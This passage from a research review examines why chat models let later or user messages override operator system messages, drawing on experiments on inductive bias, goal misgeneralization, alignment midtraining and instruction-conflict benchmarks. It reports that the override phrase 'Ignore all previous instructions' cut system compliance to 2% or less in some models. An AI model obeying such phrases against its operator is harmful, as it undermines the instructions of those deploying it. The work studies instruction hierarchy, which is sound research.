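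They also prove that linear networks are unbiased, but the bias they measure is only whether rescaling a cue changes the direction of the fitted function. In their simplified linear calculation, rescaling can change only the function's size, so this measure is always zero. The function still weights equally predictive cues by the square of their scale, which gives the same split of 0.2 and 0.8 for scales of 1 and 2.

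### What carries over to deep networks

Hermann and colleagues prove that in networks with a hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive signals and block negative ones, the more available of two equally predictive cues always has the greater influence. The proof assumes a very wide two-layer network and uses several approximations, so it doesn't cover the language models in use today. But it agrees with their experiments on deeper networks, and it supports the lesson of the linear example that a cue can have more influence because of its form, not its reliability.

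The dependence on starting weights also carries over, at least roughly, to chat models, which begin chat training with weights from pretraining on huge amounts of text. If chat training can't distinguish between two rules, the model may keep whatever leaning it already had.

The figures of 0.2 and 0.8 don't apply to a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. In the linear example, the cues enter the model at a fixed scale. A transformer computes its cues layer by layer, and training changes how it computes them, so nobody can tell a system message's scale by reading it.

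A deep network also doesn't have to blend its cues in fixed proportions. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) describes 79 transformers that learned to turn English statements into questions. From "The boy can swim", a model could learn to move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front, since both give "Can the boy swim?" The rules differ on "The boy who is tall can swim", because moving the first auxiliary gives the ungrammatical "Is the boy who tall can swim?" All 79 models handled sentences like those in training perfectly. On sentences that separated the rules, the models fell into two clusters, one for each rule.

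The same kind of ambiguous data can lead one model to one rule and another model to a competing rule, with few models in between. Similarly, chat models trained on conversations where system and user instructions agree might each follow one precedence rule fairly consistently but differ in which one they follow. An average over several models would hide this. If half of them always obeyed the operator and half always obeyed the user, the average would look the same as if every model chose between the two at random.

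### Having a feature and relying on it

The experiment by Warstadt and colleagues described earlier, which used sentences that fit both a grammatical and a superficial feature, was one of 20 such tasks in their Mixed Signals Generalization Set. The set remains one of the most systematic measurements of how a language model's bias changes with pretraining.

Each task pairs one of four linguistic features with one of five surface features. The linguistic features are an irregular past-tense verb, an adjective, a main verb ending in "-ing", and a construction that distinguishes "Sue is eager to sleep" from "Sue is likely to sleep". The surface features are the sentence's length, title-case capitalisation, the presence of "the", "the" as the first word, and "the" coming before "a". In the ambiguous training data, the two features always give the same label. In the test data, they always give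 opposite labels, and the sentences follow new templates, so a model can't succeed by recognising templates from training.

Warstadt and colleagues trained 12 RoBERTa models from scratch, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They also used the public version, which they estimate was trained on about 30 billion words. They fine-tuned every model on every task with three learning rates, and repeated this with 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences replaced by ones that fit only the linguistic feature. Including control tasks, they did 3,471 runs. They scored each run from $-1$, for a model that always followed the surface feature on the test, to $+1$, for one that always followed the linguistic feature.

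They report the scores as distributions and describe where the balance shifts. The table shows which feature the models mostly followed at each dose.

| Words of pretraining | No separating examples | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | Surface | Surface | Surface | Switch incomplete |
| 10 million | Surface | Surface | Surface | Linguistic |
| 100 million | Surface | Surface | Surface | Linguistic |
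| 1 billion | Surface | Surface | Linguistic | Linguistic |
| About 30 billion | Mixed, leaning linguistic | Linguistic | Linguistic | Linguistic |

The table summarises 20 tasks, and individual tasks could differ from the overall pattern, as the earlier example of irregular verbs and capitalised titles did.

The models succeeded on the control tasks, with the main exception that those pretrained on less than 100 million words handled the adjective and "eager to sleep" features poorly. Warstadt and colleagues left out runs where a model had failed the matching control, so the surface preference in the table doesn't come from an inability to detect the linguistic feature. The models began to prefer linguistic features only somewhere between 1 billion and 30 billion words, long after they could detect most of them. Likewise, a chat model may be able to tell system text from user text without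 using the difference to settle a conflict.

The results are also evidence against a simple law that models always learn the shallower cue. Most models relied on the linguistic feature rather than sentence length, even without training examples that separated the two. The most heavily pretrained model usually relied on a linguistic feature rather than the presence of "the", even when "the" predicted the label perfectly, a bias it had learned from ordinary text. The models had at most 125 million weights, so the thresholds in the table are mainly of historical interest. The study establishes that pretraining can change which of two equally good rules a model learns.

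### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes a well-known case from reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. The researchers used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The agent earned a reward only for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "go to the coin" and "go right" earned the same rewards. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

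The agent had learned a rule based on position, which in training had always matched the rule its designers intended. The reward was correct throughout, and no training level rewarded the agent for reaching the end without the coin. The agent hadn't overfitted, since it could handle levels it had never seen. A model could learn a similar rule from chats, where the user message is nearly always the latest one.

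A success rate alone would give a misleading picture of what the agent learned, because an agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it on the way to the end of the level. In the *CoinRun* (2023) version of the experiment, the agent picked up a randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline for accidental pickups was 55.50%. The remaining 3.63 percentage points might just reflect greater skill at staying alive. Tests of system and user messages need a similar baseline for replies that match an instruction by accident.

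A small share of informative levels was enough to change the agent's behaviour. Langosco and colleagues found that randomly placing the coin in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's pursuit of it. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could find coins anywhere in the level. Some positional shortcuts are more persistent. In a maze game with cheese in the top right corner as the target, Langosco and colleagues gradually enlarged the area where the cheese could appear, and the agent kept heading for the corner until the area was quite large.

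### Ambiguous examples in a prompt

A language model can also pick up a task from examples in its prompt. This doesn't change its weights, so any preference between two rules must come from what the model learned before. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, used such prompts to measure these preferences in two GPT-3 models, one of which had extra training to follow instructions.

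In one task, the prompt contained eight positive film reviews labelled 1 and eight negative restaurant reviews labelled 0, so the labels could stand for either sentiment or topic. When the models then labelled positive restaurant reviews and negative film reviews, both strongly favoured sentiment. On tasks with pairs of texts, the original model tended to use shallow features such as shared words, while the instruction-trained model tended to use the meaning. The extra training may have caused this difference, though the two models also differed in their pretraining data. Neither model showed a clear preference on comments that could be sorted either by toxicity or by another feature, such as the group they mentioned.

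The researchers also tried to steer the models towards the less usual feature of each pair. The instruction-trained model initially followed it on 30.5% of the test items, averaged over tasks. Adding prompt examples that fit only that feature raised the figure by 21.1 percentage points, to about 52%. The model still followed the other feature almost half the time, despite the evidence against it. This shows that a strong existing bias can outweigh evidence that would settle the question for an unbiased learner. It doesn't measure what the same examples would do in training, because examples in a prompt don't change the model's weights.

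Si and colleagues ran these tests in January 2023 on models that are now long out of date. Two lines of work from 2026 examined ambiguous training data with larger models.

### Ambiguous fine-tuning in recent models

*Midtraining* is an extra stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which a model trains on documents about how it should behave. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents that discussed a specification of their intended behaviour and values. In the paper's toy example, one model's documents explained its cheese preferences by a concern for affordability, and another's explained them by a preference for American products. Both models then had the same fine-tuning on chats that expressed preferences for certain cheeses. Each came out with the broader value that its own documents had described, a difference that the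 chats alone could not have produced.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026) describes a larger test in which two motives agreed exactly. In its fictional world, a model assigns crews to trading voyages. The model can follow a charter, with rules about things such as a crew's skills and how many voyages it has already had that year, or it can choose the cheapest crew. The charter never mentions cost, so the researchers could set prices to make the two policies agree or disagree on any voyage.

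One copy of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion weights, was midtrained on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a charter when choosing crews. A second copy was midtrained on documents about dispatchers who minimise cost. Both copies were then fine-tuned on the same kind of data, 8,192 examples in which following the charter and minimising cost led to the same crew. On new voyages where the two policies led to different crews, the first copy followed the charter 90% of the time, and the second chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. As in the linear example, training on data that fit both rules left each model close to the policy it started with.

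The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with ones that contradicted each copy's midtraining. The charter copy went from following the charter 90% of the time to 13%, while the other copy went from choosing the cheapest crew 92% of the time to 46%. The replacements had a much bigger effect when they favored low prices. Baines and colleagues acknowledge that models may already lean towards profit from pretraining, which could account for some of this difference.

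The linear example suggests why a few conflicts can matter so much. Compatible conversations require only that $w_S + 2w_U = 1$. Conflicts that are all resolved in the operator's favour add the requirement $w_S - 2w_U = 1$. The only weights that satisfy both are $w_S = 1$ and $w_U = 0$, so the score depends only on the system cue. The share of conflicts affects how long training takes to reach these weights, but not the weights themselves. If half the conflicts favour the operator and half favour the user, the best fit is a score of zero in a conflict, and each cue contributes 0.5. Baines and colleagues tried a similar mixture, with 80% ambiguous examples and 10% favouring each policy, and found that it weakened both midtrained motives.

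The method of fine-tuning also mattered. In a separate experiment with a Google Gemma 4 model, fine-tuning on ambiguous demonstrations left the charter copy with a 34% advantage over a control in following the charter. When the researchers used reinforcement learning on ambiguous voyages, without letting the model reason in writing first, the difference shrank to 8%, and both models mostly chose the cheapest crew. The correct answers were equally ambiguous under both methods, so they can't explain the change.

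Midtraining may not reliably decide such questions. Baines and colleagues found no effect in a smaller model, with about 4 billion weights, at any amount of midtraining they tried. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), the effects of documents about misaligned AI tended to disappear after later training in reasoning. Most of the results from Baines and colleagues also come from a single training run per condition, so it is unclear how much the percentages would vary between runs, though a fall from 90% to 13% is too large to dismiss lightly.

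### From these experiments to system and user messages

The experiments don't support the specific prediction that a chat model trained on compatible conversations will favour the user because the user message is the easier cue.

System and user instructions, however, are often not redundant. The coin and the end of the level both showed the agent where to go, so it could ignore one and lose nothing. But when the operator sets the language and the user sets the task, the model needs both instructions, so the linear example doesn't describe such conversations. These conversations still don't determine which instruction the model drops when it can't follow both. In all the experiments above, two cues pointed to a single answer, so they provide little evidence about how a model will handle a choice it never had to make in training.

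Explaining a model's behaviour by availability can also be circular. If we infer that the user message must be more available because the model obeys the user in conflicts, we have only restated the result. Hermann and colleagues faced this problem with photographs of birds, where networks relied on the background more than its predictivity warranted. They inferred that the background must be more available than the bird, then tested this by shrinking the background or removing its colour. The networks became better at classifying birds against misleading backgrounds. A comparable test for chat models would change the length, wording or position of the system message in training, while keeping the system and user instructions compatible in every conversation, and measure whether the model's behaviour in conflicts changed.

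Without such measurements, one can argue that a model would favour either position or role markers. The user message usually comes closest to the reply, which might make it easier to use. But the same special tokens surround every system message, and a network might learn such a fixed pattern very easily. Cacioli (2026), in *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, trained small transformers on invented sentences about the shapes, colours and textures of made-up objects. For one group of objects, the models chose the right feature 98 to 100% of the time when they could see the surrounding sentence pattern, but only 14 to 24% when they had just the noun. The low figures may partly reflect a general tendency to answer with shapes. The models were tiny and the task was unrelated, so the result is at most a reason not to assume that a model must favour position over role markers.

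Pretraining makes the prediction harder still. Warstadt and colleagues' models relied less on surface features when they were pretrained on more text, and today's chat models are pretrained on far more than 30 billion words. That text includes many examples of people giving, revising and overriding instructions. The amount of text or these examples could bias a model for or against the operator before chat training starts.

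There is good support for a weaker prediction, that if chat training contains only compatible conversations, the precedence rule a model learns will depend on its earlier training and on the training method. Developers therefore can't assume it will be the one they intended. Two developers could use identical conversations and get models that resolve conflicts in opposite ways. A small share of conflicts that consistently favour one side could also change the outcome, as 2% did for both the game agent and the crew dispatcher.

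Even this is inferred from other tasks. The fine-tuning data of Baines and colleagues contain no system prompts, and the two motives in their study concern what the model should value, not whose instruction it should obey. To find out which rule chat models learn, researchers have to give them conflicting instructions and vary the order of the messages independently of their roles.

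## Why the latest message tends to win

When researchers give chat models conflicting instructions in both orders, many models usually follow the later one. This tendency, called *recency*, has three common explanations. Pretraining may teach a model to rely on nearby text. The way a network handles position may favour some parts of the input. Or chats in which users change their minds may teach a model that later messages replace earlier ones. Recency should appear under different conditions depending on the explanation, so looking at when it appears can help distinguish them.

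### The same instructions in a different order

*Position, Role or Label?* presents WhoWins, a benchmark of 1,080 short tasks, each with up to five mutually exclusive instructions. One task is to produce structured data, and its five instructions each specify a different style for the field names, such as camelCase or snake_case. A program checks which instruction the reply followed.

Each instruction keeps the same wording, and only its source changes. The instruction can come from an operator's policy or a repository's configuration (both in the system message), the user, a tool result, or a saved note, which arrives as a labelled user message. Each source gives each option equally often, to guard against a preference for one option.

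The researchers tested 14 open-weight models with 0.6 to 122 billion weights, from the Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 and gpt-oss families. They ran the Qwen models with written reasoning on and off, for a total of 26 model settings, and scored 1,887,356 replies. The percentages below exclude replies that followed none of the competing instructions.

In the main experiment, the user, tool and note lines appeared in every order, but the system message always came first. The ranges in the table cover all the settings in each family.

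| Family | Later of two user, tool or note lines wins | System line, always first, wins |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 69–89% | 6–17% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 60–81% | 12–42% |
| gpt-oss | 51–58% | 63% and 76% |

The middle column helps to separate the effect of coming first from the effect of being in the system message. In Qwen3-14B without reasoning, the later line won 89% of conflicts, so the earlier one won 11%. The system line, which was also early, won 6%. It did badly mainly because every early line did badly. In gpt-oss-120b, an early line from another source won 49% of conflicts and an early system line won 76%, so the operator's role seems to have helped a great deal. (For gpt-oss, the operator's text goes in the developer message.)

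OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to rank developer messages above user messages, which could explain their results. But the family has only two models, and they also differ from Qwen in chat format. They also often ask a question instead of acting. If those replies count as losses for the operator, the operator's share falls to 51% in gpt-oss-120b and 35% in gpt-oss-20b.

Most of the instructions were single lines, but the later instruction's advantage didn't depend on that format. When the researchers placed instructions from 50 of the tasks inside realistic prompts, files and notes, the later one won most conflicts in 25 of the 26 settings.

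### A system message that comes last

The rules "latest message wins" and "user wins" predict different results only when the system message comes after the user message it conflicts with. If a model always followed the latest message, moving the system message from first to last would raise the share of conflicts in which the model follows it from 0 to 100%.

WhoWins tests Qwen 3 and gpt-oss with the system line placed either before or after a competing user, tool or note line. The task comes after both lines. The comparison leaves out Qwen 3.5 because its chat template rejects a system message that isn't first. Moving the system line to the later position raised the share of cases it won from 9% to 51% in Qwen3-14B without reasoning, and from 75% to 88% in gpt-oss-120b.

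Order matters in both models, but neither simply follows the latest message. Across the ten Qwen 3 settings, moving a line later raised its win rate by 20 to 48 percentage points, yet the system line won most of its conflicts in only three. Without the second layout, a developer might conclude that Qwen3-14B nearly always follows the latest message, because the system line won 9% of conflicts in the usual layout.

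### Recency between messages, primacy within them

The clearest evidence against a general preference for later text comes from a test of message boundaries. The researchers took a user's line and a conflicting saved note and sent them, in both orders, either as two separate messages before the task or as two lines at the start of the task message.

When two conflicting lines were in the same message, the first line won 72 to 95% of the time, and it won most conflicts in all 26 settings. The main experiment showed the same pattern when both lines were in the system message, where the second line won only 11 to 36% of the time. When the lines were in separate messages, the first line won only 23 to 63% of the time. For Qwen3-14B without reasoning, separating the lines reduced the first line's share from 85% to 26%.

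A test that puts two conflicting instructions in one prompt may therefore give the wrong idea of how a model handles a system message and a user message. A model that usually follows the latest message could still strongly prefer the first instruction in such a test.

Even when the conflicting instructions were in separate messages, the later one didn't always win. In the boundary test, the first of two messages won most conflicts in 6 of the 14 Qwen 3.5 settings, and the gpt-oss models were nearly even, at 53%. Yet in the main experiment, the later line won in every Qwen 3.5 setting. The position of the task may explain the difference, since it always came last in the boundary test but could come before or between the conflicting lines in the main experiment.

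The later line had less of an advantage when both lines came before the task. In Qwen3-14B without reasoning, it won 96% of conflicts when it followed the task but 75% when both lines preceded it. The later line's win rate fell by 17 to 29 points across Qwen 3 and fell clearly in 13 of the 14 Qwen 3.5 settings. For gpt-oss it fell by 6 to 11 points, too small a drop to distinguish from chance. *Position, Role or Label?* suggests that a Qwen model may treat an instruction that arrives after the task as an update to it. The experiments measure only the models' replies, so they do not test this interpretation.

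### Nearby text in pretraining

A language model spends most of its training predicting the next token of ordinary documents. The last few words usually help a great deal with this prediction, while a sentence from several pages earlier often helps little. A network can therefore reduce its loss early and easily by relying heavily on nearby text. If this reliance persists through chat training, an instruction close to the reply would have an advantage.

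If so, a recency effect should already appear in base models, which have had no chat training. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) compares base and instruction-tuned models, though on answers to arithmetic problems rather than instructions. Garcia gave models problems with correct worked solutions but changed the last line to state a wrong answer. The base version of Qwen 2.5-7B repeated the wrong answer in 90% of 100 cases, and the instruction-tuned version did so in 59%.

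The tendency was stronger in the model without instruction tuning, so pretraining alone was enough to produce it, and tuning, on balance, reduced it. But we can't conclude that pretraining causes 59 of every 90 cases of recency in a tuned model, because tuning might have removed some of the original tendency and added a different cause for following the last line. The comparison also covers only one pair of models.

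Models repeated a wrong answer most often when it came at the end of the solution. When Garcia moved it from there to a header before the question, the tuned model repeated it in only 2% of cases. In a separate test with 500 problems per position, models repeated a wrong answer 5% of the time when it was near the start of the solution, 1% in the middle and 39% at the end.

Even so, the model could be copying from the place where answers usually appear rather than showing a recency effect, since a solution normally ends with "The answer is", followed by the answer. Garcia leaves both explanations open, though in one passage he argues against recency because replacing the wrong answer with a neutral closing sentence reduced the error rate from 32% to zero. The rate would have fallen to zero under either explanation, because the neutral sentence contained no wrong answer to repeat.

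The effect also nearly disappeared in larger models, while the preference for the later instruction did not. Under the same procedure, Qwen 2.5 models repeated the wrong answer in 59% of cases with 7 billion weights, 6% with 14 billion and 1% with 32 billion. In WhoWins, Qwen3.5-122B still followed the later line in 67% of conflicts. One possible reason is that a capable model can check a wrong sum against the working above it, but can't calculate whether to follow an instruction asking for camelCase or another asking for snake_case.

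Studies of conflicting evidence give mixed support to the idea that models favor nearby text. In *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026) asked seven open-weight models to predict whether a risk score would be high or low, given a written summary and a series of numbers that pointed to opposite answers. The models were generally more accurate when the correct source came second. Position mattered more for the summary, while the numbers influenced the answer wherever they appeared.

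Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, found the opposite with larger sets of documents. He gave models yes-or-no questions on controversial subjects, each with about nine conflicting passages totaling roughly 3,500 words. The first few passages influenced the answer disproportionately. His results might differ from those of Carletti and colleagues because there was more text, or because the models already favored one answer on subjects such as nuclear power.

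In WhoWins, when two lines were in the same message, the first line won in every setting. If closeness to the reply decided the winner, the second line should have had the advantage. Pretraining may contribute to recency, but a preference for nearby text can't by itself explain why the winner depends on whether the lines are in the same message.

### Position inside the network

The second explanation concerns how a transformer combines information from different parts of its input. At each step, *attention* gives every earlier token a weight, and tokens with larger weights contribute more to the result. A simple version of the weight on token $j$ is

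$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{m_j - \lambda d_j}}{\sum_i e^{m_i - \lambda d_i}}$$

Here $m_j$ measures how relevant the token seems, $d_j$ is its distance from the current position, and $\lambda$ is a penalty for distance. Suppose two instructions seem equally relevant, one is 50 tokens further back, and $\lambda$ is 0.02. The nearer instruction then gets $e^{0.02 \times 50} \approx 2.7$ times as much weight as the other.

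Some designs build in a penalty like this, and others let training determine how distance affects attention. But the structure of a transformer can also favour early text. A token can draw only on tokens before it, so the opening of a conversation can influence how the model processes everything that follows. Naphade cites earlier work in which models used information at the start and end of a long input better than information in the middle, and other work in which the first tokens received unusually large attention weights. He connects his own finding about early documents to these results.

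An explanation that can account for a preference at either end doesn't predict much until it specifies which end should win and when. The boundary test rules out the simplest version, in which $\lambda$ is fixed. Splitting one message into two adds a few marker tokens and hardly changes any distances, so a positive $\lambda$ favours the later line in both layouts and a negative $\lambda$ favours the earlier line in both. Most Qwen settings favoured the first line within a message and the later line between messages, which no fixed value can produce.

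However, the relevance term $m_j$ can depend on the markers. A network could learn to give more weight to the start of each message and to the most recent message, which would fit the results better. The model would then be using attention to apply a learned rule, and we would still have to explain why it learned that rule. To measure how much the architecture itself contributes, researchers could train models that differ only in their position encodings and compare how they resolve conflicts, which the behavioural tests described here don't do.

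### Users who change their minds

The third explanation is the only one in which the training replies favour the later instruction. Suppose a user asks for a summary in French, receives it, and then writes, "Actually, make it English." The next reply in the training data is in English, so training rewards following the later message.

Developers want this too, since OpenAI's Model Spec makes "latest wins" the correct rule between two messages from the same user. But a model can't learn from corrections whether the rule applies only between user messages. It would reply to every correction the same way whether it had learned "the latest message wins, whoever wrote it" or "the system message wins, and otherwise the latest does."

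A small model shows why this could matter when a user contradicts the system message. Let the log odds of following the later of two conflicting messages be

$$\ln \frac{P(\text{follow later})}{P(\text{follow earlier})} = w_P + w_R\,r$$

The weight $w_P$ measures the effect of coming later, and $w_R$ measures the effect of having the senior role. The variable $r$ is 1 if the later message has the senior role, $-1$ if the earlier one does, and 0 if both have the same role. Corrections involve two user messages, so $r$ is 0 and training on them changes only $w_P$. In the usual layout, the system message comes first, so $r$ is $-1$ and the log odds of following the later message are $w_P - w_R$. The model follows the system message in most conflicts only if $w_R$ is larger than $w_P$.

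Suppose corrections have raised $w_P$ to 2, so that the model follows 88% of them. If nothing in training has raised $w_R$ above zero, the model will follow the system message in only 12% of its conflicts with a later user message. To raise that share to 88%, $w_R$ would have to be 4. A model that follows corrections more reliably therefore needs a stronger preference for the system role to reach the same share.

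We can estimate the two weights from the WhoWins results for the system line in each position. For gpt-oss-120b, shares of 75% and 88% give a $w_P$ of about 0.4 and a $w_R$ of about 1.5, as the intended rule requires. For Qwen3-14B without reasoning, shares of 9% and 51% give a $w_P$ of about 1.2 and a $w_R$ of about $-1.1$. A negative $w_R$ means the system role made the model less likely to follow the instruction, and *Position, Role or Label?* reports a similar disadvantage in a direct comparison of roles and labels. These estimates are rough because they treat user, tool and note lines alike.

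Several results fit the idea that models learn recency from corrections. People usually correct themselves in a new message, and recency appeared mainly between messages. Corrections also usually follow the request they change, and recency was strongest when the later line came after the task. Most people don't contradict themselves within a single message, so corrections wouldn't teach a model to prefer the second of two lines there. But neither this explanation nor the other two can account for why the first line should win.

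Some evidence suggests that recency also extends across roles. In the main WhoWins experiment, the later line won 89% of conflicts in Qwen3-14B, averaged over three pairings: user and note, user and tool, and note and tool. Only the first pairing consists of two user messages. If the three contributed equally, the later line won at least about 84% of the conflicts involving a tool result, even if it won every conflict between a user line and a note. So this model's recency isn't limited to user messages, although the results can't show whether it began with them.

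The idea that user corrections teach models to favor the latest message is still an inference. The developers of these models haven't published their full chat training data, so outsiders can't count the corrections in it. A direct test would fine-tune copies of one model on conversations that have different numbers of user corrections but no conflicts between system and user messages, then measure how often each copy follows the user when the two do conflict. If copies trained on more corrections followed the user more often, they would be extending the rule that later user messages override earlier ones to system messages.

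Even if corrections are the main cause, removing them from training would be a poor remedy, because the model would get worse at following users who change their minds.

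## Why the user's message tends to win

In ordinary chats the user writes last, so a model that follows the latest message will usually follow the user. Some models may also give user messages extra weight regardless of position. Testing this requires comparing the two roles in the same position, and so far the results depend on the model. In several Qwen 3 settings, an instruction wins less often when it is in the system message than when it is in a user message in the same place. In gpt-oss, system instructions win at least as often as user instructions overall.

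### What training could teach about the two roles

System messages in training may be too generic to matter. Early Llama models, as Geng, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Control Illusion*, used fixed system messages, mainly for consistency. If $s$ is the system message, $u$ the user's message and $y$ the reply, then the average loss that a model saves by using the system message is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(y \mid s, u) - \log p(y \mid u)\big]$$

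This is zero when $s$ never changes, because a sentence that opens every conversation can't help to predict how one reply differs from another.

Even when the system message varies, the user's message usually predicts more of the reply. In the French example, "Answer in French" might reduce the loss on the first token by 3.9 nats. It helps little after that, since the French words already in the reply show which language to continue in. The user's article helps to predict names and facts throughout the reply. If we assume it reduces the loss by one nat on each of 200 tokens, the total reduction is about 50 times as large. A network that favours easily used cues might therefore rely more on the user's message.

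Preference data could add to this if raters, the people who choose between replies, judge them as a user would. Suppose the system message asks for French, the user writes in English, and the rater sees one summary in each language. Raters who read the system message might choose the French summary 90% of the time, and those who skip it only 10% of the time. If half of the raters skip it, the two summaries win equally often. If two thirds skip it, the French summary wins only 37% of the time, and most of the labels are wrong.

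All three explanations are still conjectures. Researchers could test them directly by training copies of a model with different shares of generic system messages, or by hiding the system message from some raters, and then comparing how the resulting models handle conflicts. Tests of finished models can check only some of the explanations' predictions.

### Forty-one conflicts in eight models

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, tested eight models on 41 pairs of constraints that no reply can satisfy together. One pair is replying in JSON and replying in plain English, and another is opening with "Hello" and opening with "Greetings". They tested every pair both ways, swapping which constraint was in the system message, and used a program to check which constraint each reply followed.

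The researchers combined the pairs with 50 tasks, five wordings of the system instruction and five of the user's. The plainest wordings only state the constraint, while others add pressure, such as a user's "Ignore all previous instructions" or an operator's claim to absolute priority. With the controls, this made 114,800 prompts per model.

Without a conflict, every model followed the constraint at least 94% of the time, whether it came from the system message or the user. This counts against the simplest version of the first explanation, in which models never learn to use system messages because those messages are generic. In conflicts, the share of replies that followed the system message ranged from 10% in Llama-3.1-8B to 96% in the most compliant model.

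Llama-3.1-8B therefore follows system messages reliably until a user contradicts them. Training only on conversations where the system and user instructions don't conflict could produce this behavior. The result doesn't show that this happened with Llama-3.1-8B, because its training may have included conflicts where the target response followed the user.

The effect of wording also varies by model. "Ignore all previous instructions" cut system compliance to 2% or less in both Llama models tested. An operator's claim to absolute priority raised compliance by 27 points in gpt-oss-20b but hardly changed it in Llama-3.1-8B.

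### What the control holds fixed

A model might side with the user in these tests because of the order of the two constraints. To check this, Balp-Straffon and colleagues put both constraints in a single user message and measured how often the first one won. They then subtracted this rate from the rate at which the system constraint won when it was in the system message, using the plain wordings. A positive difference means the system constraint won more often than the first constraint did in the single user message. The eight models fell into three groups.

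| Group | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| System message helps | Gemma-4-31B +45, gpt-oss-20b +20, Gemma-4-E4B +19 |
| Little difference | Gemma-3-27B +2, Gemma-4-E2B −3 |
| System message hurts | Qwen2.5-7B −15, Llama-3.3-70B −26, Llama-3.1-8B −29 |

Gemma-3-27B serves as a check because its chat template has no system role and puts the operator's text in the user's turn. The two prompts in the subtraction are therefore nearly identical, and the difference should be close to zero. The difference rises with model size within the Gemma 4 family, but size alone doesn't produce it, since the larger Llama model scores almost as low as the smaller one.

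Balp-Straffon and colleagues call the last group anti-hierarchy. The label may be too strong, because moving a line from the user message to the system message changes its role and also puts a message boundary between the two lines. *Position, Role or Label?* reports that in WhoWins, such a boundary alone cut the first line's share by 20 to 61 points. A model that gave both roles equal weight could therefore score −15 or −29 just because the lines were in separate messages.

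If the two effects simply add up, then

$$\text{difference} = \text{effect of the role} + \text{effect of the boundary}$$

Both studies tested gpt-oss-20b. Its boundary effect in WhoWins was about −20 points, so a difference of +20 would imply a role effect of about +40. The control would then have hidden half of the system role's advantage.

For the models in the last group, even the sign of the role effect is uncertain. WhoWins didn't test Qwen2.5-7B, but in Qwen3-8B without reasoning, the first line lost 53 points when the lines were separated. If Qwen2.5-7B behaved the same way, its role effect would be +38 points. That estimate is hard to believe given how later Qwen models respond to the system role, and it shows that little can be inferred from the −15 without a boundary measurement for the same model and tasks.

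The move also separates the operator's instruction from the task, while the user's instruction stays beside it. The user's instruction might win because it is part of the request the model is answering. If that were the main reason, repeating the task in the system message should have helped the operator. When Geng and colleagues tried this, system compliance fell in five of their six models, including from 47% to 31% in GPT-4o, and rose only in GPT-4o mini. This result isn't decisive, because the user still stated the task last, and a model might treat the second request as replacing the first.

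### The same line in two roles

WhoWins includes a comparison that keeps the messages separate. The researchers sent the operator's line either in the system message or, word for word, in a user message. In both cases the line kept a heading such as "Operator policy for this deployment." The conflicting line came in a message of its own, and the task followed both. The table gives the share of conflicts that the operator's line won in two models. (As before, the system role for gpt-oss means its developer message.)

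| Model | First, system role | First, user role | Last, system role | Last, user role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 9% | 25% | 51% | 68% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75% | 68% | 88% | 54% |

In Qwen3-14B, putting the line in the system role rather than the user role lowers its win rate by 16 or 17 points, whether it comes first or last. Position matters even more, since in the user role the line wins 25% of conflicts when it comes first and 68% when it comes last. When a user overrides this model's system message in an ordinary chat, recency probably contributes more than the roles do. In gpt-oss-120b, the system role helps in both positions, especially when the line comes last.

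When the operator's line came first, putting it in the system role instead of the user role reduced its share in all 24 Qwen settings, by 5 to 38 points. Dividing the results by task weakens what would otherwise look like good evidence for a separate user preference. The next table shows how many points the line gained or lost from this change of role, again with the line first. The ranges cover all the settings in each family.

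| Task | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call a tool or write a file | −49 to −6 | −30 to −9 | −14 to −11 |
| Put steps in order or refuse an action | −29 to 0 | −27 to 0 | +19 to +26 |
| Format the output | −4 to +3 | −4 to +13 | +11 to +14 |

For tools and file writing, the system role did worse in all 26 settings, including both gpt-oss models. Output formats showed no clear drop in any setting. If a model gave less weight to every instruction in the system role, the drop should have appeared in format tasks too.

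The tool definitions might explain part of this pattern. All three families' chat templates list the available tools in the system or developer turn. An operator's line in that turn sits beside the definitions, while the same line in a user message comes after them. Format tasks have no task tools, so the line has few or no definitions beside it. But the definitions can't be the whole explanation, because ordering and refusal tasks also have tools, and the system role helps gpt-oss on those tasks. Adding unused tools to the format tasks would test whether the definitions cause a drop.

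Most of the 41 constraints in the eight-model benchmark concern format, wording and style, and none requires a tool. In WhoWins, no Qwen model shows a clear penalty for the system role on the most similar tasks. Qwen2.5-7B's negative score on the benchmark may therefore come more from the message boundary than from the role, but this is a guess, because it compares different models and tests.

The Qwen 3 results are better evidence of a role effect when the operator's line comes last. The template still puts the tool definitions in a system turn at the start, but the operator's line is in a later message, away from them. In 6 of the 10 Qwen 3 settings, the line still won less often in the system role than in the user role, by 3 to 17 points. One setting showed a clear gain of about 3 points, and the other three showed no clear difference. So being next to the tool definitions can't explain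 the whole disadvantage. However, a system message so late in a conversation is unusual, and these models may follow it less often because they saw few examples like it in training.

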